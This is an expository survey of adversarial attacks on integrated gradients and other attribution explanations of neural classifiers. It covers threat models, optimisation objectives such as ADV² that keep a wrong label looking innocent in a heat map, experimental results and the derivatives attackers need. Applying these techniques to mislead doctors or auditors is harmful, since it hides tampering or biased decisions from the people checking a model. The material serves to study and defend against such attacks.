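# Adversarial attacks on path-based explanations of neural networks

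## What is a path-based explanation, and which parts of it can an attacker change?

A path-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output with an attribution, which is a list of numbers measuring how much each input feature contributed to that output. For a photograph, the features are pixels, and people usually view the attribution as a heat map laid over the picture. To get the numbers, a computer follows a path from a reference input, such as an all-black image, to the real one, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. The best-known path-based method is integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

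An adversarial attack on such an explanation is a deliberate change that alters the attribution but not the network's prediction. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, trace the first one to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou's *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), published later in the same year as IG. In that paper's medical example, a network labels a tissue image as malignant, and a doctor uses the attribution to decide where to take a biopsy. If someone has altered the image so that the heat map points elsewhere but the label is still correct, the doctor biopsies the wrong place and cannot detect the tampering from the label.

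### Scores, gradients and saturation

A classifier takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. If an image gets 4.1 for "dog", 2.7 for "wolf" and 0.3 for "cat", its label is "dog". An attribution explains one score at a time, normally the highest, and F(x) stands for that score below. Ghorbani and colleagues take F to be the raw score, before the final step (softmax) converts scores into probabilities, as do Sarpong and Commey (2026) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Sundararajan and colleagues defined IG for functions with values between 0 and 1. The attribution divides up whatever number F returns, so anyone comparing two heat maps needs to know which convention each one uses.

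The gradient of F at x lists the partial derivatives ∂F/∂x₁, …, ∂F/∂xₙ. Each one is the rate at which the score changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Early methods used the gradient as an attribution, but it describes F only in the immediate neighbourhood of x, so it can miss a feature's effect on the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

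This is called saturation, and it can occur even where a function isn't perfectly flat. In Sarpong and Commey's example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the output rises by about 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, yet the gradient at x = 1 is about 0.034. Similarly, once an image contains enough fur and snout for a very high dog score, adding a little more of either barely raises the score.

### Following a path from a baseline

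The remedy is to use the gradient over the whole route from a low output to a high one. Choose a baseline x′, the reference input at which the route starts, and a path γ(t) that leads from x′ at t = 0 to x at t = 1. A path method gives feature i the attribution

Aᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γ′ᵢ(t) dt

where γ′ᵢ(t) is the speed at which the path is changing feature i at time t. At each moment, in other words, one multiplies the score's sensitivity to the feature by how fast the feature is moving, and adds up the results.

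IG is the path method whose path is the straight line γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′). On a straight line each feature moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which can come out of the integral:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

So the IG attribution of a feature is its total change multiplied by the average gradient with respect to it along the line. For the saturated network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full increase in f from baseline to input.

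That the attribution came out equal to the rise is no accident. IG attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. To prove it, let g(t) = F(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the score along the line. The chain rule gives the first line below, and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives the second:

g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′))

F(x) − F(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(t) dt = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x)

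Completeness lets us read each attribution as a share of the network's score, which we can't do with a gradient alone. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs for −3%.

Now take a network with two features, F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Along the straight line both features equal t, so the score is ReLU(2t − 1), which stays at 0 until t = 0.5 and then rises to 1. Both partial derivatives are 0 before that point and 1 after it, so each averages 0.5. Each feature changes by 1, so the attribution is (0.5, 0.5). It sums to 1, which equals F(1, 1) − F(0, 0), as completeness requires.

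The proof works for every path method because the total depends only on the path's endpoints, but the split between the features also depends on the route. On the same network, a path that first raises x₁ to 1 and then raises x₂ gives attributions of (0, 1), because the score does not rise until x₂ starts to increase.

### Computing the integral, and the check that comes with it

For a real network nobody solves the integral exactly. Software replaces it with an average of the gradients at m evenly spaced points on the line:

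IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁…ₘ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the true value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system whose output was more nonlinear. They advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′) and to increase the number of steps, m, if the two don't match.

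The two-feature network shows why. With m = 5, the points lie at t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Three of the five are past the halfway mark, so each feature gets 0.6 and the sum is 1.2, which is 20% too high. With m = 21, eleven points are past it and the sum is 22/21, or about 1.05. The check is therefore good for detecting coarse integration. It is no use for detecting tampering, because any pair of attributions that sums to 1 passes, including (0, 1) and (7, −6) as well as the correct (0.5, 0.5).

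Whoever computes the explanation must also choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that carries no signal and has a score close to zero, so that the attribution divides up only the real input's score. They suggest a black image for image models and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical code. A near-zero score alone is not enough. They point out that a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can produce an image with a zero score for "elephant". If that image were the baseline, the heat map could contain artefacts unrelated to the input.

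Developers have used the method in much this form ever since. The 2017 paper used it to explain a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the attribution was concentrated on a few pixels that looked like lesions. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski, 2026) applies it to networks that classify news articles as real or fake.

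### What the axioms leave out

Much of the justification for IG comes from axioms, which are properties that a reasonable attribution should have. These include completeness and implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. A third axiom requires zero attribution for any feature on which the function does not depend. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that IG is the only path method that always treats interchangeable features alike, but other researchers later found counterexamples to parts of that argument. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) re-established IG's uniqueness with four new results, each based on a different set of axioms.

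None of these sets limits how far the attribution may move between two neighbouring inputs to the same model, which is the property that matters most when there is an attacker. Sarpong and Commey list it as a separate requirement, Lipschitz stability, which requires a constant L such that the distance between two attributions is never more than L times the distance between the two inputs. IG can satisfy every axiom in the previous paragraph and still violate Lipschitz stability.

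A small change in the input can move all of the credit from one feature to another. Take F(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0), a function that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn discuss for a different reason. At (1, 1) IG does not exist, because the straight line from the baseline runs along the crease where the function has no partial derivatives. At (1, 0.99) the first feature is larger along the whole line, and the attribution is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1) it is (0, 1). These two inputs differ by only 0.01 in each feature, and both have a score of 1 and satisfy completeness. Networks with max or ReLU units have many such creases. Sarpong and Commey record IG as continuous in its input, but this example suggests reading that entry as a statement about smooth functions.

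### What an attacker may control

The input is the obvious target. Research on attacking classifiers began there, with the adversarial example, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes in its taxonomy of attacks as a modified test sample that resembles the original but changes the prediction to one of the attacker's choosing. Such a change to the label is a prediction attack. An explanation attack leaves the label alone and aims at the attribution. Ghorbani and colleagues write it as a search for the perturbation δ that solves

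maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and label(x + δ) = label(x)

Here I(x) is the attribution at x, and D is some measure of how much two attributions differ. This form is untargeted, so any large difference counts as success. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts it with targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to produce a particular heat map.

The expression ‖δ‖∞ is the maximum norm, the largest change to any single feature, and ε is the limit on it. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, each pixel can become at most 8 steps lighter or darker. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this norm because it tightly controls the change to each feature. It is a poor measure of the total change. For example, a perturbation that shifts all 10,000 pixels of a 100 × 100 grey image by 8 has a maximum norm of 8 and a Euclidean length of 800.

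On the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), an attacker with ε = 0.1 can move the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9). The score is still 1, and the attribution becomes (0.55, 0.45). This is a much smaller change than in the attack on max(x₁, x₂), where an ε one tenth as large reversed the attribution. How much an attacker can change the attribution by moving the input depends on the shape of the function between the baseline and the input.

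In practice, attackers may face tighter limits than ε. *SoK*, by Noppel and Wressnegger, describes attackers who must find a single perturbation that works on many inputs, and attackers who control only a patch of the input, as with a sticker on a road sign.

The baseline and the path are settings of the explanation method. An attacker can change them without altering the input or the network, so the prediction stays the same. On the two-feature network, replacing the baseline (0, 0) with (1, 0) changes the attributions from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). Whoever runs the explanation software can make this change, and that may be the company whose model is being audited. Noppel and Wressnegger treat control over the whole system as the strongest form of attack and give hiding biased decisions as a typical aim.

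An attacker may also control the model's weights. The constraint then applies to the model's overall behaviour, since a network that performed badly would fail its tests before deployment. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish two versions of this constraint. The weaker one allows only a small drop in accuracy on test data. The stricter one requires the altered model to give the same label as the original on nearly all inputs, including those the original gets wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate can meet the weaker constraint and still disagree on up to 20% of inputs, if they make their mistakes on different inputs.

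Because IG satisfies implementation invariance, an attacker can't alter its attributions by rewiring the network without changing the function it computes. The function itself has to change somewhere along the path. Such a change can be easy to hide. Suppose the two features are switches that are always 0 or 1. The network ReLU(x₁ + 9x₂ − 9) then gives the same score as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) on all four possible inputs, so no test on real data could tell them apart. Its IG attribution at (1, 1) is (0.1, 0.9), because the two functions differ at intermediate points that lie on the path but never occur in real data.

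### What an attacker may know

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. They might know the architecture but not the weights, for example. NIST acknowledges that the white-box assumption is very strong, but researchers use it to see how a system performs in the worst case.

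This scale is incomplete for explanation attacks. Noppel and Wressnegger also include the explanation method and its parameters among the things an attacker may know. For IG, the most important of these parameters is the baseline. An attacker who has a full copy of the network may still have to guess what heat map a hospital's software will produce from it.

Explanations can also leak information. *SoK* (2026), a systematisation of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, argues that the terms "black-box" and "white-box" conflate what the attacker knows about the model with what the deployed system returns. A service can keep its weights secret and still return gradients, which can be far more informative than a label alone. For example, a user who receives IGᵢ and knows the baseline can divide IGᵢ by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, provided the difference is not zero, to get the network's average gradient for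 that feature along the line from the baseline to the input. The operator may underestimate such a user by treating them as an outsider with only query access.

### Measuring how far an attribution has moved

To judge whether an attack succeeded, we need to measure how much it changed the attribution. Ghorbani and colleagues use two measures that depend only on the order of the features. The top-k intersection is the share of the k most important features that remain in the top k after the attack. Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete rankings. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. For n features without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the change in a feature's rank.

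Suppose an attack has the following effect on an input with five features.

| Feature | Attribution before | Rank before | Attribution after | Rank after | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 0.10 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0.20 | 3 | 0.15 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |

The top two features changed from A and B to D and A, so the top-2 intersection is 50%. The top-3 intersection is 67%, since A and C stay in the top three and B drops out. The squared rank changes add up to 14, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 14/(5 × 24) = 0.3.

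The two measures can give different results. If the attack had left A and B in place and reversed the order of C, D and E, the top-2 intersection would be 100% but the rank correlation only 0.6. In an image, most pixels have attributions close to zero, and their order can change without visibly affecting the heat map, so a low rank correlation alone is weak evidence that a viewer would be misled. Top-k intersection is closer to what people look at, but it doesn't account for where the features are. A heat map that shifts sideways by one pixel can lose much of its top k while looking the same to a doctor.

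Neither measure accounts for size or sign. Ghorbani and colleagues first take absolute values and rescale them to sum to 1, so a pixel that counted for the label looks the same as one that counted equally against it. The rescaled values no longer satisfy completeness.

A top-k intersection such as 50% also needs a baseline for comparison. If the ranking after the attack were random, the intersection would average k/n, which is 40% for the top two features out of five but only 0.5% for the top 50 pixels out of 10,000. Ghorbani and colleagues add a more demanding baseline by randomly moving every pixel up or down by ε and measuring how much the attribution changes.

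## How does attacking an explanation differ from attacking a prediction?

Both kinds of attack look for a small perturbation δ, and both usually keep every feature within ε of its original value. They differ in what δ has to achieve. A prediction attack solves

find δ such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and label(x + δ) ≠ label(x)

A prediction attack tries to change the label, whereas an explanation attack must keep label(x + δ) = label(x) while maximising D(I(x), I(x + δ)), the change in the attribution, within the same perturbation bound ε.

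A network can resist every prediction attack within ε and still be open to explanation attacks, which matters to anyone who tests networks for robustness. If no perturbation within ε can change the network's label for x, prediction attacks fail, but an explanation attacker can use any perturbation within ε because they all satisfy the label constraint. For example, let the score for "dog" be max(x₁, x₂), the function on which a step of 0.01 reversed the attribution, and let the score for "wolf" always be 0. Near (1, 0.99), no small perturbation can change the label, so an explanation attacker can take that step.

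The two attacks also have different criteria for success. An attacker targeting a prediction can stop as soon as the label changes. Attributions change by degrees, so an attacker targeting an explanation must choose a measure D of the change and decide how much is enough.

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that changes the explanation of a text's classification while keeping the predicted label the same. The program goes through the text word by word and tries near-synonyms. It discards any replacement that changes the label and keeps the remaining one that most reduces the correlation between the old and new attributions. In one news story, it replaced "location" with "places", "romania" with "rumania" and "rumsfeld" with "clinton". The network still classified the story as world news, with a score of 0.97 instead of 0.99,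 but the correlation between the two IG attributions was −0.07. Some of that change may be legitimate, since replacing Rumsfeld with Clinton changes whom the story is about.

### Keeping the label and keeping the score

In that example the score barely moved, but the label constraint would have allowed a much larger change. For the earlier image with scores of 4.1 for "dog" and 2.7 for "wolf", an attack could lower the dog score to 2.8 without changing the label. If the baseline stays fixed, then by completeness the attributions must sum to 1.3 less than before, and anyone who keeps a record of scores could notice the drop.

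A more careful attacker keeps the score as well. Researchers have used both constraints: Ghorbani and colleagues and Ivankay and colleagues require only the same label, while the general definition in Baniecki and Biecek's survey asks for similar outputs. For IG with a fixed baseline, keeping the score exactly has a simple consequence:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x + δ) − Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x + δ) − F(x) = 0

The attacker can only move credit between features, without changing the total. The network F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with baseline (0, 0) and ε = 0.1, illustrates how this differs from attacking a prediction.

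| Perturbation | Input | Score | Attribution | Share of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.2 | (0.6, 0.6) | 50% |
| (0.1, 0) | (1.1, 1) | 1.1 | (0.576, 0.524) | 52.4% |
| (0.1, −0.1) | (1.1, 0.9) | 1 | (0.55, 0.45) | 55% |

The perturbation (0.1, 0.1) raises the score as far as ε allows but doesn't help change the split. The perturbation (0.1, −0.1) changes the split as far as ε allows and leaves the score at 1. On this network, an attacker can therefore keep the score fixed without limiting how much credit they shift, but this won't be true of every network.

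The table also shows why the choice of D matters. If D is the sum of the absolute changes in the attributions, the perturbation (0.1, 0.1) counts as a change of 0.2 and (0.1, −0.1) as a change of 0.1. Maximising this D would select (0.1, 0.1), even though it leaves the explanation looking the same. Rescaling the attributions to sum to 1 before comparing them, as Ghorbani and colleagues do, avoids this.

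"Redistribute" may sound mild, but attributions can be negative, so completeness puts no limit on the amounts.

An attacker who keeps one score fixed may still change others. Suppose the dog score stays at 4.1 while the wolf score rises from 2.7 to 3.5. After softmax, the probability of "dog" falls from 79% to 64%. The IG attributions for the raw dog score still add up to the same total, but those for the probability add up to 0.15 less. To leave no trace in the output, the attacker has to preserve every number the system reports.

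### A wrong label with an innocent explanation

Some attackers want the model to predict the wrong label while the explanation still looks right. This became a goal because researchers had proposed using explanations to detect prediction attacks. An ordinary prediction attack often disturbs the heat map, so a strange heat map could reveal the attack. An attacker who also controls the heat map can avoid being detected this way.

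| Attacker's goal | Label | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prediction | changes | the attacker ignores it |
| Change the explanation | stays the same | changes |
| Hide a wrong prediction | changes | stays close to the original, or matches a map the attacker chose |

An attacker with access to the model can also combine a wrong label with a misleading map. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* describes a "red-herring" attack in which a hidden trigger in the input changes both the label and the map, and the false map draws the analyst's attention away from the trigger.

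Hiding a wrong prediction is only worth the effort if somebody looks at the explanation. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) similarly argues that an attack's design should depend on who is looking. In mass content filtering, for example, people can't examine each prediction thoroughly. But a user with moderate expertise expects the explanation to clarify the label, and so has more reason to be persuaded by a false one.

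Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, carried out the first systematic study of this goal. Their attack, ADV², puts the two aims into one objective:

minimise ℓ_prd(x + δ) + λ · ℓ_int(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The prediction loss ℓ_prd is small when the network gives a high probability to the wrong class the attacker chose. The interpretation loss ℓ_int is the squared distance between the current heat map and the one the attacker wants, which can be the original map. λ sets the weight of ℓ_int relative to ℓ_prd. Minimizing both losses from the start proved inefficient, so the attack first minimizes ℓ_prd alone for a fixed number of steps, such as 400, and then minimizes both together.

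Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything about the network and the explanation method. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly and let the attacker change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. They attacked four explanation methods: the plain gradient; CAM, which computes importance from the network's last convolutional layer; MASK, which searches for the pixels that most lower the score when replaced by noise; and RTS, a separate network trained to predict the heat map.

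ADV² produced the chosen wrong label for 96% to 100% of images, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. An ordinary prediction attack did about as well but changed the heat maps much more. The table gives the average change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, for ResNet-50 and a competition-winning skin lesion classifier.

| Explanation method | Photographs: prediction attack | Photographs: ADV² | Skin lesions: prediction attack | Skin lesions: ADV² |
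|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

For the skin lesions, the highlighted regions before and after the attack overlapped by more than 62% of their combined area, whichever method produced the heat map. A doctor who used the heat map to check the diagnosis would have had little reason to doubt the wrong label.

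The attack could also impose a map unrelated to the image. Zhang and colleagues picked a random wrong class and, independently, a random rectangle or circle for the heat map to highlight. The attack still produced the wrong label in at least 99% of cases. With CAM, the map differed from the chosen shape by 0.04 per pixel and from the original map by 0.50. With the plain gradient, the differences were 0.10 and 0.16, so the attacker had much less control over the map. The researchers concluded that an explanation method captures only part of how a network behaves, which lets an attacker manipulate the label and the map separately.

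### Why the two aims conflict on integrated gradients

None of those experiments used IG. Zhang and colleagues dealt with it by a proof, which shows that the two losses pull against each other. They took the original image as the baseline for the attacked one, but the same argument works with any fixed baseline. By completeness, and because the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes,

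|F(x + δ) − F(x)| = |Σᵢ (IGᵢ(x + δ) − IGᵢ(x))| ≤ Σᵢ |IGᵢ(x + δ) − IGᵢ(x)|

If an attack raises a class's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the attributions for that class must therefore change by at least 0.8 in total. An attack that changes the explanation but keeps the score has no such minimum, because the score difference is 0. In this sense, hiding a wrong prediction is harder with IG than changing an explanation.

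The attack is still quite possible, though. Zhang and colleagues point out that it may need only a small change in the probability and may tolerate a larger change in the map. The bound also applies to the sizes of the attributions, but people look at their pattern. Suppose the baseline has a probability of 0, all the attributions are positive, and each one grows ninefold. Their sum rises from 0.1 to 0.9, as the bound requires, but the two heat maps look identical if the software rescales each one before displaying it.

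*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a stronger version of the conflict by looking at two classes at once. To get the dog image classified as a wolf, an attacker has to close the gap of 1.4 between the two scores by lowering the dog score, raising the wolf score, or both. Each class's attributions must change by at least as much as its score, so the changes in the two maps must add up to at least 1.4. The attacker can put all of this change into the wolf map, so an auditor who compares only the dog maps from before and after the attack may see no difference.

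Boopathy and colleagues showed this using CAM on a photograph of a monkey that an attack made the network classify as a fish. An attack designed to preserve only the monkey map succeeded, but it changed the fish map even more than an ordinary prediction attack did. When the attack had to preserve both maps, the total difference stayed high even for larger ε. A defender can use this only by comparing the maps with those of the unaltered image, which a hospital doesn't have if it receives the image after the tampering.

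Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested IG directly in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*. They adapted ADV² to sequences of measurements, such as heartbeats, and used it to attack a transformer network explained with IG. They allowed each value to change by up to 10% of the sequence's range. Each dataset had a reference region that the explanation should highlight. In the heartbeat data, this was the part of the beat on which doctors base the diagnosis. The recordings of physical activity and brain waves had no such annotation, so they used the top 10% of the original attribution instead. The match in the table below is the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the attribution picks out the reference region, with 1 for a perfect match.

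| Data | Prediction attack: wrong label | Prediction attack: match | ADV²: wrong label | ADV²: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (synthetic) | 84% | 0.19 | 84% | 0.42 |
| SeqComb-MV (synthetic) | 73% | 0.18 | 73% | 0.28 |
| Heartbeats | 95% | 0.20 | 95% | 0.28 |
| Physical activity | 59% | 0.65 | 59% | 0.68 |
| Brain waves | 19% | 0.62 | 19% | 0.63 |

Adding the second aim barely reduced how often the attacker produced wrong labels, but outside LowVar it improved the match only modestly. Wang and colleagues also designed their own attack, which changes only a few connected stretches of time and adjusts the frequencies within them. It did better, with a match of 0.55 on LowVar and 0.71 on physical activity. With TIMEX++, an explanation method designed for time series, the same attack reached 0.85 and 0.88.

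The researchers take this as a sign that IG is harder to control. The figures may also be low because IG didn't match the reference regions well in the first place. On the heartbeats, random noise that seldom produced the chosen wrong label gave a match of 0.20, the same as the prediction attack. ADV² therefore made attributions for wrong diagnoses look more medically sensible than attributions for slightly noisy heartbeats that were usually classified correctly.

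Wang and colleagues also measured the conflict between the two losses. On both synthetic datasets in the table, giving more weight to the wrong label steadily raised the success rate and lowered the match with the reference. The attacker has to compromise between the two, as we would expect from the inequality for IG.

### Does an attack on one method work on another?

An attacker often won't know which explanation method the victim uses. This wouldn't matter if a perturbation made against one method also worked against another, which is called cross-method transfer.

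Zhang and colleagues found little transfer between explanation methods. They used ADV² to design inputs that preserve one method's heat map, then computed the maps of the other three. An input that preserved the gradient map changed the CAM map by 0.24 per pixel, slightly more than an ordinary prediction attack did (0.22). Inputs designed for MASK changed the RTS map by 0.74, more than three times as much as the ordinary attack. There was some transfer from CAM to RTS, as inputs designed for CAM changed the RTS map by 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary attack.

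The four methods work in very different ways, which might explain the result. But Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, found that attacks transferred poorly even between similar methods. They altered photographs so that the label stayed the same but the heat map resembled that of a different image. All the methods they compared, including IG, pass information backwards through the network. Yet when they attacked guided backpropagation and then explained the altered photographs with layer-wise relevance propagation, the second method's map moved much less towards the target.

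The results for text are more favourable to the attacker. Ivankay and colleagues reported that their word replacements still worked when the attacker knew neither the network nor the explanation method. The attackers' aims may account for much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded only if the second method reproduced the original map, and Rieger and Hansen's only if it reproduced a particular new one. Ivankay and colleagues counted any large change as a success, and there are many more ways to spoil a map than to produce a specific one. Replacing a word is also a coarser change than adjusting a pixel by 3%, and more likely to affect every method.

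More recent evidence suggests that attacks partly transfer between similar methods. Wang and colleagues separately trained two pairs of classifier and explanation method, one with TIMEX++ and one with its predecessor TIMEX, and tested attacks made for one pair on the other. On LowVar, their attack produced the chosen wrong label in about 67% of cases in either direction. The explanations matched the reference about half as well as under a direct attack, scoring 0.36 instead of 0.75 on TIMEX and 0.42 instead of 0.85 on TIMEX++. Ordinary prediction attacks scored only 0.22 and 0.26 when transferred. Because the classifier changed along with the explanation method, the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from each. It also did not include IG.

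Keeping the explanation method secret therefore offers some protection against an attacker who needs a particular heat map, but less against one who would accept any wrong map. Secrecy may not help against an attacker who can alter the network itself. Rieger and Hansen note that in earlier work, attacks that modified the network's weights carried over to every explanation method considered.

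## Why can a classifier attack not be reused unchanged?

Researchers had effective attacks on classifiers before anyone attacked an explanation, so it is natural to ask how much of the older method still works. The standard iterative attack, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, starts at the original input and repeats one step:

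x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x)))

L is the loss, which grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label. For each feature, sign(∇L) is +1 if raising the feature would raise the loss and −1 if it would lower it. The attack moves every feature by α in the direction of its sign, and Π returns any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value to within that limit.

Ghorbani and colleagues kept this loop when they attacked explanations, but replaced L with D, a measure of how far the attribution has changed. They took 300 steps and returned the image with the largest D among those that still had the original label. The constrained-optimisation framework of small uphill steps within a fixed limit therefore carries over, but the classifier's objective and gradient do not.

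### A different objective

For the network F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the gradient of the score at (1, 1) is (1, 1). A classifier attack designed to lower the score therefore reduces both features equally, which leaves the credit relative to the baseline (0, 0) evenly split between them. A perturbation of (0.1, −0.1) changes the split, but it is perpendicular to the direction of the classifier attack.

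Ghorbani and colleagues compared the two attacks for plain-gradient attributions, using a network with one hidden layer and the score Σⱼ vⱼ · g(wⱼ · x), where g is the activation function, such as ReLU or a smooth version of it. The score's gradient weights each hidden unit by the slope g′, and how fast that gradient changes depends on the curvature g″. A unit far past its bend has a steep slope and almost no curvature, so it affects a classifier attack but barely affects an explanation attack. For 1,000 small photographs, the researchers also measured the angle between the direction that most damages the prediction and the one that most damages the explanation. They concluded that an explanation's fragility can be orthogonal to the prediction's.

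The new objective also has to keep the predicted label unchanged. Ghorbani and colleagues ignore the label during the loop and afterwards discard images whose label has changed. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, add a penalty for any change in the network's outputs. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, penalise a perturbation only when another class scores higher than the original, then shrink the final perturbation if it still changes the label.

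The starting point may also have to change. A classifier attack can start at the unaltered input because the loss normally has a nonzero gradient there. If D measures distance from the original attribution, it has its minimum of 0 at the unaltered input, so a smooth D has zero gradient there. Myana and colleagues start from randomly displaced inputs, which avoids the problem.

### The derivative of an IG attribution

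To take a step, the attacker needs the derivative of D with respect to every feature j. By the chain rule, this is

∂D/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ (∂D/∂IGᵢ) · (∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ)

The first factor follows from whatever formula the attacker chose for D. The second is the rate at which feature i's attribution changes when the attacker changes feature j. Recall that

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The input appears in two places: in front of the integral, and inside it, where it determines the points on the path. When xⱼ increases by 1, the path point at t moves by t. The product rule and the chain rule then give

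∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ = [i = j] · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dt + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ t · ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dt

where [i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same feature and 0 otherwise, and the derivatives of F are those at the path points. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) derived this formula in *Explaining Explanations* for a different purpose, which was to measure how features interact.

The first term is the average gradient along the path, which the software has already computed for the attribution. The second term contains second derivatives, which a classifier attack never computes. They measure how the score's sensitivity to one feature changes as another feature changes.

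For example, let F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0). Then IG₁ = x₁x₂/2, and its derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁/2. The formula gives the same result. Its first term is 0 because the features differ, and its second term is x₁ · ∫₀¹ t dt = x₁/2 because the mixed second derivative of F is 1 everywhere.

Completeness can be used to test any implementation, because with a fixed baseline, the derivatives of all the attributions with respect to xⱼ must sum to ∂F/∂xⱼ.

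### Why software gets it wrong for ReLU networks

Janizek and colleagues point out that the formula requires continuous second derivatives, which ReLU networks do not have. On the two-feature network, the score starts to rise where the path crosses the kink, at t = 1/(x₁ + x₂). From there to the end of the path the partial derivatives are 1, so

IG₁ = x₁ · (1 − 1/(x₁ + x₂))

Differentiating this directly at (1, 1) gives 0.75 with respect to x₁ and 0.25 with respect to x₂.

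Software calculates derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. With 100 path steps, the program for IG₁ multiplies x₁ by the average of 100 slopes. At (1, 1), 50 of the slopes are 1 and 50 are 0, including the slope at the kink, which software usually sets to 0. Automatic differentiation treats each slope as a constant, because the second derivative of ReLU is 0 everywhere except at the kink. It therefore calculates the derivative of IG₁ as 0.5 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂. By symmetry, the derivative of IG₂ with respect to x₁ is 0. The derivatives of IG₁ and IG₂ with respect to x₁ then sum to 0.5, but the derivative of the score with respect to x₁ is 1, so the result fails the completeness test.

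The software does not account for the kink moving along the path. If x₂ rises from 1 to 1.1, the kink moves from t = 0.5 to t = 0.476. The part of the path with slope 1 becomes longer, so IG₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.524.

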